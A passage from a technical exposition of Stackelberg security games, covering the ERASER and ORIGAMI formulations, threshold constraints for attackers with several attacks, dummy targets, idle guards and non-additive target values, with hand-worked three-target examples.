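| $k - u_t \ge 0$ | $k$ is at least what $t$ is worth to the attacker | The same |
| $k - u_t \le (1-a_t)M$ | $k$ is at most what $t$ is worth, so $k = u_t$ | No effect |

Casorrán, Fortz and colleagues, in *A study of general and security Stackelberg game formulations*, also derive ERASER from a larger program, a variant of DOBSS that bounds the defender's payoff by $d$ instead of introducing products. Eliminating the lottery variables gives exactly ERASER and leaves the value of the linear relaxation unchanged, so the smaller program gives a solver equally good bounds.

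### Why an optimal solution is an equilibrium

The attack set $\Gamma(c)$ contains every target that is worth the most to the attacker at coverages $c$. In any feasible solution, let $t^*$ be the target with $a_{t^*} = 1$. Since $k \ge u_t$ at every target and $k \le u_{t^*}$, $k = u_{t^*}$ and no target is worth more than $t^*$. So $t^*$ belongs to $\Gamma(c)$. Conversely, any coverages within the budget and any target in their attack set form a feasible solution when $k$ equals that target's worth to the attacker.

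Only the constraint for $t^*$ limits $d$, so maximising $d$ raises it to $U_d(t^*,c)$. The optimal value of the program is therefore

$$\max_{c}\ \max_{t \in \Gamma(c)} U_d(t,c),$$

which is the general formula for the leader's value in an SSE, written in coverages.

An SSE also needs a rule $g$ for the attacker's reply to every commitment, and the solution fixes only his reply to $c$. Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues construct the other replies. For any coverages $c'$ that the defender does not choose, let $g(c')$ be the target in $\Gamma(c')$ that is best for her, and let $g(c) = t^*$. The three conditions for an SSE then follow:

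1. The commitment is optimal. The pair $(c', g(c'))$ is feasible in the program, so its value to the defender cannot exceed the optimum.
2. The attacker best-responds, because every reply comes from the attack set.
3. Ties go to the defender. This holds at $c'$ by construction. If it failed at $c$, some other target in $\Gamma(c)$ would give her more, and choosing it would be a feasible solution with a larger $d$.

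The attacker's replies to coverages the defender doesn't choose are credible, since each is what the attacker would want to do if the defender chose that coverage. The rule also applies to lotteries, since a lottery affects the payoffs only through its coverages.

The proof does not assume that a guard helps the defender or hurts the attacker, so ERASER is still correct when $\Delta U_d(t)$ or $\Delta U_a(t)$ is negative.

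### A three-target game solved by hand

Suppose the defender has one guard and three targets. Target 1 is the example target from earlier.

| Target | Defender, guarded | Defender, unguarded | Attacker, guarded | Attacker, unguarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −20 | −10 | 30 |
| 2 | −4 | −8 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 0 | −50 | −20 | 5 |

The attacker's expected payoffs are $u_1 = 30 - 40c_1$, $u_2 = 20 - 20c_2$ and $u_3 = 5 - 25c_3$. Fixing the attack variables leaves three linear programs, one for each target.

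If the attacker strikes target 1, the defender's payoff is $-20 + 25c_1$, so she wants $c_1$ as large as possible. But target 1 must stay at least as attractive to him as target 2, so $30 - 40c_1 \ge 20 - 20c_2$, or $c_2 \ge 2c_1 - 0.5$. With one guard, $c_1 + c_2 \le 1$, so $c_1$ can be at most 0.5, which gives her a payoff of −7.5.

If the attacker strikes target 2, the defender maximises $-8 + 4c_2$. Target 2 is at least as attractive to him as target 1 only if $c_1 \ge 0.25 + 0.5c_2$, and the budget then gives $c_2 \le 0.5$. Her maximum payoff is therefore −6, at $c_2 = 0.5$.

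The attacker strikes target 3 only if targets 1 and 2 are each worth no more than 5 to him. That requires $c_1 \ge 0.625$ and $c_2 \ge 0.75$, which add up to more than one guard, so this program has no solution.

The optimum is $c = (0.5, 0.5, 0)$ with an attack on target 2, $k = 10$ and $d = -6$. Target 3 gets no guard, although the defender has by far the most to lose there. If she posted the guard at target 3 every day, the attacker would strike target 1 unopposed, and she would get −20.

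The instance also shows why $M$ must be chosen carefully. At the optimum, an attack on target 3 would give the defender −50, which is 44 less than $d$, so the constraint for target 3 requires $M \ge 44$. With $M = 30$ the constraint would become $d \le -20 + 50c_3$, and the solver would send the guard to a target that nobody attacks. Casorrán and colleagues give a safe constant for each target. When the payoff differences are positive, the constant is $\max_s U_d^c(s) - U_d^u(t)$ in the defender's constraint and $\max_s U_a^u(s) - U_a^c(t)$ in the attacker's. For target 3 these are 55 and 50. Larger constants are also safe, but they loosen the linear relaxation.

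### A version without whole numbers

For a single attack, the binary variables are not actually necessary. Casorrán and colleagues write a program in which $y_{st}$ stands for the product $c_s a_t$, the coverage of target $s$ when the attacker strikes $t$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise}\quad & \sum_t \big(U_d^u(t)\,a_t + \Delta U_d(t)\,y_{tt}\big)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & U_a^u(t)\,a_t - \Delta U_a(t)\,y_{tt} \ \ge\ U_a^u(s)\,a_t - \Delta U_a(s)\,y_{st} \ \text{ for all } s,t,\\
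& \sum_s y_{st} \le K a_t, \qquad 0 \le y_{st} \le a_t, \qquad \sum_t a_t = 1 .
\end{aligned}
$$

Building on a result of Conitzer and Korzhyk for general games, they proved that the program has the same optimal value when the $a_t$ may be fractions. If $a_t$ is positive, dividing all the $y_{st}$ for that $t$ by $a_t$ gives coverages at which $t$ is a best response. The objective is therefore an average, with weights $a_t$, of values attained in the separate linear programs, so it cannot exceed the largest of their optimal values. In the three-target game, the objective is at most $-7.5a_1 - 6a_2$ with $a_3 = 0$, so putting all the weight on target 2 is optimal.

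This formulation needs about $n^2$ variables instead of $2n$. For several attacks, the same approach would need a separate set of coverages for each possible set of $L$ targets.

### ORIGAMI

In the three-target game, the programs for targets 1 and 2 had different objectives but gave the same coverages. Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues use this in an algorithm called ORIGAMI (Optimizing Resources in GAmes using Maximal Indifference). It assumes positive payoff differences, solves no optimisation program, and uses the defender's payoffs only in its last step.

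To hold the attacker's best payoff down to $k$, the defender must cover every target with $U_a^u(t) > k$ at least enough that $u_t \le k$:

$$c_t \ \ge\ \frac{U_a^u(t) - k}{\Delta U_a(t)} .$$

ORIGAMI starts with no coverage and lowers $k$ step by step, giving each target exactly this minimum. The attack set grows as $k$ falls past the unguarded payoffs of less attractive targets, and the attacker stays indifferent among all the targets in it. For the three-target game, the coverage it needs at each level is:

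| Attacker's best payoff $k$ | $c_1$ | $c_2$ | $c_3$ | Guards needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 0 | 1.375 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.95 |

ORIGAMI jumps between the levels at which a new target joins, here 30, 20 and 5. Getting down to 20 takes a quarter of a guard. Getting down to 5 would take 1.375 guards in total, more than the defender has, so ORIGAMI stops adding targets and divides the remaining 0.75 between targets 1 and 2. To keep them equally attractive, it uses the proportion $1/\Delta U_a(t)$, which is 1/40 to 1/20. Target 1 gets another 0.25 and target 2 gets 0.5, which gives the optimal coverages found above. Finally, the defender looks up the target in the attack set that is best for her, which is target 2, at −6.

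### Why minimising the attacker's payoff is enough

ORIGAMI minimises the attacker's payoff. Since the game is not zero-sum, this is not obviously the same as maximising the defender's payoff. Some other ways to use the one guard show the difference.

| Coverages | Target struck | Attacker's payoff | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 30 | −20 |
| (0.4, 0.6, 0) | 1 | 14 | −10 |
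| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 2, by tie-breaking | 10 | −6 |
| (0.6, 0.4, 0) | 2 | 12 | −6.4 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 20 | −8 |

The defender does better at coverage (1, 0, 0), where the attacker gets 20, than at (0.4, 0.6, 0), where he gets 14, so lowering his payoff does not always raise hers. Even so, the coverages that minimize his payoff are the same ones that maximize hers.

The reason is that only one target is struck. Let $k^*$ be the lowest level the defender can hold the attacker to, and $c^*$ the minimum coverages for that level. Consider any other coverages $c$, at which the attacker's best payoff is $k \ge k^*$, and suppose he strikes $t$. Then $u_t = k$, and solving for the coverage gives

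$$c_t = \frac{U_a^u(t) - k}{\Delta U_a(t)} \ \le\ \frac{U_a^u(t) - k^*}{\Delta U_a(t)} = c^*_t .$$

Under $c^*$, target $t$ is therefore also in the attack set, with at least as much coverage. An attack on it is worth at least as much to the defender as under $c$, and the tie-breaking rule selects the target in the set that is best for her, so no alternative can give her a higher payoff than $c^*$. The argument does not extend to several attacks, because her total payoff then depends on the coverage of more than one target.

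### When a target is fully covered

With two guards in the same game, ORIGAMI lowers $k$ to 0 and stops after using 1.95 guards. Target 2 then has coverage 1, and an attack there still gives the attacker 0, so more coverage cannot reduce his best payoff. At these coverages, an attack gives the defender −1.25 at target 1, −4 at target 2 and −40 at target 3. The attacker is indifferent among the three, so he breaks the tie in her favor and strikes target 1.

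If the defender put the spare 0.05 on target 1, an attack there would be worth −2 to the attacker. He would strike target 2 instead, and her payoff would fall to −4, so she has to leave the spare guard time idle or put it on target 3.

ORIGAMI-MILP, a second version by Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, prevents this mistake with binary variables. It has a variable $\gamma_t$ that is 1 if $t$ is in the attack set:

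$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise}\quad & k\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \gamma_t \in \{0,1\}, \qquad 0 \le c_t \le 1, \qquad \sum_t c_t \le K,\\
& u_t \le k, \qquad k - u_t \le (1-\gamma_t)M, \qquad c_t \le \gamma_t \ \text{ for every } t.
\end{aligned}
$$

The last constraint allows coverage only on targets in the attack set. Target 1 needs coverage, so $\gamma_1 = 1$ and $u_1 = k = 0$, which fixes $c_1$ at 0.75. The program contains none of the defender's payoffs.

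Both versions leave the attacker with several targets of equal expected payoff, and his attitude to risk may then decide which one he strikes. Qian, Haskell and Tambe (2015), in *Robust Strategy against Unknown Risk-averse Attackers in Security Games*, give an example with two targets and one guard. The attacker's payoff from a successful attack is 1 at target 1 and 2 at target 2, and his payoff from a failed attack is −1 at either. The SSE coverages of 0.4 and 0.6 give him an expected payoff of 0.2 at both targets, and in the model he strikes target 2, where the defender also expects 0.2. But a cautious attacker prefers target 1, where he is more likely to succeed. If the defender's payoff from an unguarded attack on target 1 is −100, she then expects −59.6, whereas always guarding target 1 would have limited her loss to 1. The usual remedy of slightly lowering the coverage of target 2 works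 only if the attacker is nearly indifferent to risk. Qian and colleagues instead maximise the defender's worst-case payoff over all risk-averse attackers, and they prove that zero-sum games need no such correction.

### Finding the attack set faster

ORIGAMI may update every coverage each time a target joins the attack set, so its running time grows with $n^2$. This matters when a larger algorithm calls it many times. Clanin and Bhattacharya report that ASPEN, the algorithm for air marshals' tours, uses ORIGAMI for bounds and branching. Shi, Tang and colleagues (2018) also call it repeatedly in *Designing the Game to Play* to find bounds for a defender who can change the attacker's payoffs as well as place guards.

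They speed it up with a binary search on the size of the attack set. If the targets in $\Gamma$ use up all $K$ guards and are equally attractive, their common worth to the attacker is

$$k = \frac{\sum_{t\in\Gamma} U_a^u(t)/\Delta U_a(t)\ -\ K}{\sum_{t\in\Gamma} 1/\Delta U_a(t)} .$$

A binary search sorts the targets by unguarded payoff, from highest to lowest, and first tries the top half as $\Gamma$. The set is too large if some target in it would need negative coverage, and too small if $k$ is below the unguarded payoff of the next target. In the three-target game with one guard, all three targets give $k \approx 8.3$. This set is too large, because target 3 is worth only 5 even without a guard and would need negative coverage. Target 1 alone gives $k = -10$, which is below the 20 available at target 2, so that set is too small. Targets 1 and 2 give $k = 10$, which passes both tests. Each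 test takes time proportional to $n$, and the search needs about $\log_2 n$ of them, so the total time, including sorting, grows with $n \log n$.

Lerma, Kreinovich and Kiekintveld (2011) had already given an algorithm with the same growth rate in *Linear-Time Resource Allocation in Security Games with Identical Fully Protective Resources*. They search for the level $k$ at which the coverages add up to exactly $K$, and sort the guarded payoffs along with the unguarded ones to detect fully covered targets. This search can overshoot when some target is fully covered. In the two-guard example, it would raise $c_1$ to about 0.77, and the attacker would strike target 2. They therefore add a final pass, which checks for each target whether the defender would gain by lowering its coverage until the attacker finds it as attractive as the best fully covered target.

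If a guarded attack is worth nothing to the attacker and no target is fully covered, Lerma and colleagues can avoid sorting the targets. They split the undecided targets at their median unguarded payoff, test which half contains the boundary of the attack set, and discard the other half. Each step halves the undecided group, so the total work is proportional to $n + n/2 + n/4 + \dots$, which is less than $2n$.

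## Encoding the best response of an attacker who strikes several targets

ERASER compares every target's worth to the attacker with a single number $k$, the most he can earn from one attack. An attacker with $L$ attacks usually strikes targets that are worth different amounts to him, so one maximum no longer describes his choice. At fixed coverages, he solves

$$\text{maximise}\ \sum_t u_t a_t \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_t a_t = L, \qquad a_t \in \{0,1\}.$$

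Because payoffs are additive, each target $t$ that the attacker strikes adds $u_t$ to his payoff, regardless of which other targets he strikes. His best response is therefore to strike the $L$ targets with the highest $u_t$. The defender's program cannot sort the targets in advance, because their ranking depends on the coverages, which are variables in the program. It needs linear conditions that hold exactly when the chosen targets are the top $L$.

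### The threshold test

Korzhyk and colleagues give a game with three targets, one guard and two attacks. The last two columns show the defender's optimal coverages and each target's resulting value to the attacker.

| Target | Defender, guarded | Defender, unguarded | Attacker, guarded | Attacker, unguarded | $c_t$ | $u_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −2 | 5 | 6 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | −9 | −10 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 3 |
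| 3 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The attacker strikes target 1 and either target 2 or target 3. In both cases, each target he strikes is worth at least 3, and the one he spares is worth at most 3.

This holds in general. A set $S$ of $L$ targets is a best response exactly when some threshold $\theta$ satisfies

$$u_t \ge \theta \ \text{ for every } t \in S, \qquad u_t \le \theta \ \text{ for every } t \notin S.$$

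Suppose first that $S$ is a best response. If the attacker replaces a target $s$ in $S$ with a target $r$ outside $S$, his total changes by $u_r - u_s$, which cannot be positive. So every target in $S$ is worth at least as much as every target outside it, and we can take $\theta$ to be the lowest $u_t$ in $S$.

Now suppose that some $\theta$ separates $S$ from the rest, and let $S'$ be any other set of $L$ targets. The two sets have the same size, so if $m$ targets are in $S$ but not in $S'$, then $m$ targets are in $S'$ but not in $S$. Targets in both sets cancel, and

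$$\sum_{t\in S}u_t - \sum_{t\in S'}u_t \;=\; \sum_{t\in S\setminus S'}u_t - \sum_{t\in S'\setminus S}u_t \;\ge\; m\theta - m\theta = 0 .$$

No other set earns the attacker more, so $S$ is a best response.

With 100 targets and five attacks, comparing $S$ with every alternative would take about 75 million inequalities. Comparing each struck target with each spared one takes $5 \times 95 = 475$. Using the threshold takes only one inequality per target, plus one extra variable.

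The threshold need not be unique. If the guard in the example always stands at target 1, the targets are worth 5, 4 and 3, and any $\theta$ from 3 to 4 works. The attacker would lose 4 if he had one fewer attack and gain 3 if he had one more, so $\theta$ is a marginal value of an attack between these two amounts. In linear programming terms, it is the dual variable of the constraint $\sum_t a_t = L$, just as $k$ is a dual variable in DOBSS.

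### The constraints

The attack variables turn the test into linear constraints:

$$\sum_t a_t = L, \qquad u_t \ge \theta - M(1-a_t), \qquad u_t \le \theta + M a_t \quad \text{for every } t.$$

The constraints are linear because $u_t = U_a^u(t) - c_t\,\Delta U_a(t)$ is linear in the coverage. The threshold $\theta$ is a continuous variable, and $M$ is a big-M constant, as in ERASER.

| Constraint | If $a_t = 1$ | If $a_t = 0$ |
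|---|---|---|
| $u_t \ge \theta - M(1-a_t)$ | $u_t \ge \theta$ | No effect |
| $u_t \le \theta + M a_t$ | No effect | $u_t \le \theta$ |

Chen and colleagues use the same constraints in their program for attackers whose strength varies. Both inequalities are necessary. Without the lower bound on struck targets, a very high $\theta$ would make any set of $L$ targets feasible, and without the upper bound on spared targets, a very low $\theta$ would do the same. The solver would then choose the attack that is best for the defender, even if the attacker would not choose it.

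Changing $\sum_t a_t = 1$ to $\sum_t a_t = L$ in ERASER is not enough either, because its constraints make every struck target worth exactly $k$, the maximum. In the example, target 1 is always worth at least 5 to the attacker and the other two at most 4, so two targets can never both be worth $k$ and the program would have no solution.

### Ties and randomised attacks

At coverages $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$, the constraints allow the attacker to strike either targets 1 and 2 or targets 1 and 3, with $\theta = 3$ in both cases. The defender gets −10.5 from the first attack and −2 from the second. Since the program maximises her payoff over the attack variables as well as the coverages, it selects targets 1 and 3. For any coverages, the feasible attacks are exactly the best responses. The optimal value is therefore the defender's payoff in an SSE, as in ERASER, and the program needs no separate tie-breaking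 constraint.

The defender can also make the attacker strictly prefer the attack she wants. Target 3 already has no coverage, so she does this by raising the coverage of target 2. At $(0.499, 0.501, 0)$, target 2 is worth 2.998 to him and target 3 is worth 3, so he strikes targets 1 and 3. Her payoff falls only from −2 to −2.002.

As in the 2×2 game, a margin that small does not protect her against an attacker who makes mistakes. If he picks target 2 instead of target 3, she loses about 8.5. Bulinski and colleagues define the gap of an equilibrium as the most the leader can lose from an unfavourable tie-break. They proved that if the leader's payoffs are drawn at random from a wide range, an optimal commitment is unlikely to be mixed and have a small gap.

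The program assumes that the attacker picks one set of targets. He could also randomise between tied sets, but, as with a single attack, no mixture of best responses is better for the defender than the best of them. Korzhyk also states the threshold test for randomised attacks, in which the attacker always strikes targets worth more than $\theta$ and never strikes targets worth less, so only targets worth exactly $\theta$ can have an attack probability between 0 and 1.

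The attack variables $a_t$ still have to be whole numbers because they switch the constraints on and off. With $a_t = 0.5$, each inequality has slack of $M/2$, so a large $M$ removes both conditions on $u_t$.

### Attacks that the attacker would rather withhold

The constraint $\sum_t a_t = L$ forces the attacker to use all $L$ attacks, even if one has a negative expected payoff. Suppose the three-target game solved by hand earlier has two guards and two attacks, and the guards always stand at targets 1 and 3. Striking targets 1, 2 and 3 then gives the attacker −10, 20 and −20. He strikes target 2 and, because he must use his other attack, also strikes target 1, where a guard is certain to catch him. The defender gets $5 - 8 = -3$. If the attacker could hold back, he would strike only target 2 and she would get −8, so the constraint would overstate her payoff by 5, her reward for catching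 an attack he would not make.

Changing the constraint to $\sum_t a_t \le L$ does not solve the problem. The solver could then satisfy every constraint by setting every $a_t$ to 0 and $\theta$ to a number above every $u_t$, which would mean that nobody attacks, whatever the defender does.

The correct fix is to keep the equality and add $L$ dummy targets that are worth 0 to both players, whether guarded or not. Attacking a dummy represents withholding an attack. If the attacker attacked a real target with a negative expected value to him, he would have at most $L-1$ attacks left for the dummies, so at least one dummy would be unattacked. The threshold $\theta$ would then have to be at least 0 because of the unattacked dummy and below 0 because of the attacked target, which is impossible. So he never attacks a real target at an expected loss. In the example, he attacks target 2 and one dummy,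 with $\theta = 0$, and the defender gets −8. Korzhyk's proof that computing the defender's optimal commitment is hard uses dummy targets in the same way.

With dummies, the defender can deter an attack by lowering a target's worth to the attacker to 0 or less. Her own payoffs determine whether she wants to. She prefers no attack at target 2, where she loses 4 even if the guard is there, but she prefers an attack at target 1 when it is guarded, because she then gains 5.

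Dummies are unnecessary when the attacker gains from every attack, including one on a guarded target. Clanin and Bhattacharya assume this, so their attacker always uses all his attacks.

### Guards who stay idle

A similar question is whether the defender must use all her guards. ERASER requires $\sum_t c_t \le K$, which lets guards stay off duty. For games with several attacks, Korzhyk and colleagues, Clanin and Bhattacharya, and Chen and colleagues all write the budget as an equality. The equality is harmless in a simultaneous-move game. The attacker does not see the coverages, so an extra guard cannot change what he strikes, and since $\Delta U_d(t)$ is positive, it can only help the defender. But when she commits first, an extra guard at one target can lead him to strike another.

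Consider a game with three targets, two guards and two attacks.

| Target | Attacker, unguarded | Attacker, guarded | Defender, unguarded | Defender, guarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 5 | −21 | −20 |

The defender wants to keep the attacker away from target 3, where a guard barely reduces her loss. Even with a permanent guard, target 3 is worth 5 to him, so he attacks targets 1 and 2 only if each is worth at least 5 to him, which limits their coverage to at most 1/6 each. At $(1/6, 1/6, 1)$, all three targets are worth 5 to him. Under the tie-breaking rule he attacks targets 1 and 2, and she gets −2.5 from each, for a total of −5. One guard always stands at target 3. The other guard covers target 1 with probability 1/6 and target 2 with probability 1/6, and is off duty the rest of the time.

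If both guards must always work, the coverages add up to 2. Target 3 can take at most 1 of that, so targets 1 and 2 share at least 1 and one of them has coverage of at least 1/2. That target is worth at most 3 to the attacker, less than target 3, so target 3 is always among the two he strikes. His other attack goes to whichever of targets 1 and 2 has less coverage. If that coverage is $c$, the defender gets

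$$-24 + c_3 + 3c, \qquad\text{where}\quad 2c + c_3 \le 2 .$$

This is at most −21, which the defender gets by guarding targets 1 and 2 permanently and leaving target 3 open. Requiring her to use all her guards lowers her payoff by 16.

The loss can arise only when guards and attacks together outnumber the targets. If an optimal solution leaves part of the budget unused, the defender can add the unused coverage to targets that the attacker spares. Those targets become less attractive to him, so the same $\theta$ still separates the attacked targets from the spared ones, and her payoff does not change. The $n - L$ spared targets can absorb up to one guard each. If $K \le n - L$, she can therefore always use up the budget, and the equality does not lower her payoff. This condition holds in every game with a single attack, since $K$ is smaller than $n$. It also holds in the model of Chen and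 colleagues, in which the coverages add up to 1, as long as the attacker spares at least one target. It fails in the example, where $n - L = 1$ and there are two guards.

The inequality is the right constraint if guards can credibly stay off duty, which is not always possible. Korzhyk and colleagues consider air marshals who fly some legs of a tour as civilians. The marshals would have to commit to not intervening in a hijacking, and the attacker would have to believe them. In the example, an attacker who suspects that the second guard is secretly on duty may prefer target 3. If the defender cannot convince him otherwise, the equality describes her situation better, and −21 is the realistic figure.

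If the budget equality in a program with dummy targets counts coverage of the dummies, it still lets guards stay idle, because a guard assigned to a dummy protects no real target.

### One attacker with several attacks, or several attackers

The constraint $\sum_t a_t = L$ describes one attacker who spreads $L$ attacks over different targets, not $L$ independent attackers with one attack each. Independent attackers with the same payoffs would see the same coverages and all prefer the same target, and if several targets were equally good, the tie-breaking rule would send them all to the same one.

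The game from Korzhyk and colleagues shows how much this can matter. Suppose each attack counts separately, so two attacks on a target give the defender twice the payoff of one.

| Coverages | One attacker with two attacks | Two attackers with one attack each |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | Strikes 1 and 3, defender gets −2 | Both strike 1, defender gets −2 |
| (1, 0, 0) | Strikes 1 and 2, defender gets −10 | Both strike 1, defender gets 0 |

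The defender's best commitment against two independent attackers is to guard target 1 permanently, but against a single attacker with two attacks, this commitment exposes target 2 and gives the defender −10. Chen and colleagues allow for both cases by adding up the defender's payoffs from all the attackers, each of whom may strike several targets. Korzhyk and colleagues instead treat several attacks on one target as a single attack, which would halve the payoff of −2 in the right-hand column.

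If the attackers are identical and independent and their attacks count separately, the defender can solve the single-attack program and multiply its value by $L$. If they plan together and divide the targets among themselves, the constraint $\sum_t a_t = L$ is appropriate.

### Targets that interact

The threshold test depends on additive payoffs. Suppose power lines 1 and 2 back each other up, and target 3 is a separate installation. All three are unguarded, and the attacker has two attacks.

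| Targets struck | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|
| 1 alone | 1 |
| 2 alone | 1 |
| 3 alone | 5 |
| 1 and 3 | 6 |
| 2 and 3 | 6 |
| 1 and 2 | 12 |

The attacker's best choice is to strike both lines. No threshold can separate them from target 3, because it would have to be at most 1, the individual value of each line, and at least 5, the value of the installation. The constraints therefore rule out his best response and allow only attacks that include target 3. The proof fails at the swap. If he has chosen targets 1 and 3, replacing target 3 by line 2 changes his payoff by $1 - 5 = -4$ according to the individual values, but he gains 6 because line 1 is already down.

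Wang and Shroff (2017), in *Security Game with Non-additive Utilities and Multiple Attacker Resources*, give an example with a 20-node network whose value is the sum of the squared sizes of its connected parts, which is 400 while the network is whole. Removing node 1 or node 2 lowers the value by 39, and removing node 3 or node 4 lowers it by 75, so nodes 3 and 4 are the better single targets. But removing nodes 1 and 2 together cuts the network apart and lowers its value by 238, compared with 142 for nodes 3 and 4. In a zero-sum game in which the players choose single nodes or one of these two pairs, a defender who assumes additive payoffs guards nodes 1 and 2 with probability 0.34 instead of the correct 0.63. She would then lose about 157 on average to an attack on nodes 1 and 2, compared with about 89 if she used 0.63.

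To handle such payoffs, Wang and Shroff split the payoff from a set of targets into parts. The 238 for nodes 1 and 2 consists of 39 for each node and an interaction of 160. The interaction is −8 for nodes 3 and 4, and all interactions are zero in an additive game. Coverages alone no longer determine the expected payoffs, so for every set of targets with an interaction, the defender also needs the probability that guards cover all of it and the probability that they cover none of it. If the attacker can strike at most a fixed number $c$ of targets, the number of such sets grows no faster than $n^c$.

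They then prove that the defender's optimal commitment can be computed in polynomial time exactly when a problem without an attacker can. In this problem, each single target and each interacting set has a weight, which may be negative, and the goal is to find the assignment of guards with the largest total weight, counting a set only if the guards cover all of it. With additive payoffs, only single targets have weights, and this is the problem Xu identified for a single attack. With interacting pairs, the problem is NP-hard. For example, if every pair has a weight of 0 or 1, it amounts to finding the $K$ members of a network with the most links among themselves.

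Wang and Shroff describe polynomial-time methods for two special cases of zero-sum games in which each guard has a cost and the number of guards is not fixed. In the first, the defender protects the connections of a tree-shaped network. In the second, the targets fall into groups of at most about $\log n$ targets each, and the groups do not affect one another.

Another option is to approximate the game with an additive one, to which the threshold constraints apply. Clanin and Bhattacharya define a nearest additive game for any security game and prove that it is unique. However, an additive game cannot preserve strong interactions between targets. In the 20-node network, any additive payoffs that are correct for nodes 1 and 2 separately give 78 for the pair, but the true value is 238.

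## The complete program and a worked solution

The threshold constraints describe which targets the attacker strikes. The program also needs the defender's payoff as a linear function of its variables. An attack on $t$ gives her $U_d^u(t) + c_t\,\Delta U_d(t)$, and this counts only if $a_t = 1$, so her total is

$$\sum_t a_t\big(U_d^u(t) + c_t\,\Delta U_d(t)\big) = \sum_t \big[U_d^u(t)\,a_t + \Delta U_d(t)\,a_t c_t\big].$$

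The products $a_t c_t$ make this nonlinear. ERASER avoids them by using a single variable $d$ for the payoff from the one attacked target, but with several attacks the payoff is a sum over a set of targets that the solver must find.

### Replacing the products

The product variable $z_t$ stands for $a_t c_t$. Four linear inequalities, known as the McCormick inequalities, tie it to the two factors:

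$$z_t \le c_t, \qquad z_t \le a_t, \qquad z_t \ge a_t + c_t - 1, \qquad z_t \ge 0.$$

| | Upper bounds on $z_t$ | Lower bounds on $z_t$ | Only possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_t = 0$ | $c_t$ and 0 | $c_t - 1$ and 0 | 0 |
| $a_t = 1$ | $c_t$ and 1 | $c_t$ and 0 | $c_t$ |

The defender's objective requires only the two upper bounds on $z_t$. Since $\Delta U_d(t)$ is positive, maximising her payoff raises $z_t$ to the smaller of $c_t$ and $a_t$, which is $c_t$ at an attacked target and 0 at any other. The smaller of two numbers between 0 and 1 is never below their sum minus 1, so the lower bounds hold automatically. This is also true for fractional $a_t$, so adding the lower bounds would not tighten the linear relaxation. If $\Delta U_d(t)$ were negative at some target, maximisation would lower $z_t$ instead, and the lower bounds would be necessary.

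The replacement is exact only because $a_t$ is binary. If $a_t$ and $c_t$ were both 0.5, the four inequalities would allow any $z_t$ from 0 to 0.5, while the true product is 0.25. Hajikazemi and Steinke (2024), in *Solving bilevel problems with products of upper- and lower-level variables*, study leader-follower problems in which continuous variables of the two sides multiply each other. Big-M constraints do not make those problems linear, so Hajikazemi and Steinke approximate the products around a current solution and repeat, but do not prove that the process converges. In the security game, restricting $a_t$ to 0 and 1 loses nothing, because the attacker always has a best response that is a plain set of targets.

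### The full program

With the products replaced, the program for $K$ guards and $L$ attacks is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise}\quad & \sum_t \big[U_d^u(t)\,a_t + \Delta U_d(t)\,z_t\big]\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_t a_t = L, \qquad a_t \in \{0,1\},\\
& \sum_t c_t \le K, \qquad 0 \le c_t \le 1,\\
& z_t \le c_t, \qquad z_t \le a_t \ \text{ for every } t,\\
& u_t \ge \theta - M(1-a_t), \qquad u_t \le \theta + M a_t \ \text{ for every } t,
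\end{aligned}
$$

where $u_t$ is shorthand for a linear expression in $c_t$ and not a separate variable.

The program has $n$ binary variables and $2n+1$ continuous ones, namely the coverages, the product variables and the threshold. It has four inequalities for each target and two constraints that involve all the targets, for a total of $4n+2$, not counting simple bounds such as $c_t \le 1$. With 100 targets, it has 301 variables and 402 constraints, regardless of the number of guards and attacks. If the attacker may withhold attacks, the $L$ dummy targets also count toward $n$.

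A bilevel optimisation problem has another optimisation problem among its constraints. Here the outer problem is the defender's and the inner one is the attacker's. *Disciplined Bilevel Programming* (2026) uses a security game as an example for BLVPY, a general modelling tool. BLVPY lets the leader choose among the follower's optimal responses, which is the tie-breaking rule of a strong Stackelberg equilibrium.

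Chen and colleagues solve an extended version of the program, in which the number of attacks and the attacker's payoffs can vary. To check it, they solved 50 random games with three to nine targets both with the program and by solving a linear program for every possible response. The optimal values agreed to within about one part in a million in all 50 games.

### Why the program returns an equilibrium

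Take any feasible solution and let $S$ be the set of targets with $a_t = 1$. By the threshold test, $S$ is a best response to the coverages $c$. Since $z_t$ is at most $a_t c_t$, the objective is at most the defender's actual expected payoff when she commits to $c$ and the attacker strikes $S$.

Conversely, take any coverages within the budget and any best response $S$ to them. Set $a_t$ to 1 on $S$ and 0 elsewhere, let $z_t = a_t c_t$, and let $\theta$ be the lowest $u_t$ in $S$. If $M$ is large enough, this solution is feasible, and its objective equals the defender's expected payoff. The optimal value is therefore

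$$\max_{c}\ \max_{S \in BR(c)}\ \sum_{t \in S}\big(U_d^u(t) + c_t\,\Delta U_d(t)\big),$$

which is the leader's value in an SSE. The attacker's replies to coverages that the defender does not choose follow as they did for ERASER.

An optimum always exists because there are finitely many sets $S$, and for each one the remaining problem is a linear program over a closed and bounded set of coverages. At least one of these programs is feasible, since every $c$ has some best response. The defender carries out the optimal coverages by turning them into a lottery with comb sampling.

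The constant $M$ matters only in the converse step. If it is too small, the program excludes some of the defender's commitments, but each remaining solution is still a valid commitment paired with a best response. The program's optimal value can therefore be lower than the best the defender can achieve, but never higher.

### The three-target example, one attack set at a time

The game from Korzhyk and colleagues has three targets, one guard and two attacks. In the notation of the program, the attacker's expected payoffs are

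$$u_1 = 6 - c_1, \qquad u_2 = 4 - 2c_2, \qquad u_3 = 3 - 2c_3,$$

and the defender maximises

$$-2a_1 - 10a_2 - a_3 + 2z_1 + z_2 + z_3 .$$

The attacker has three possible pairs of targets, so the optimum is the best of at most three linear programs.

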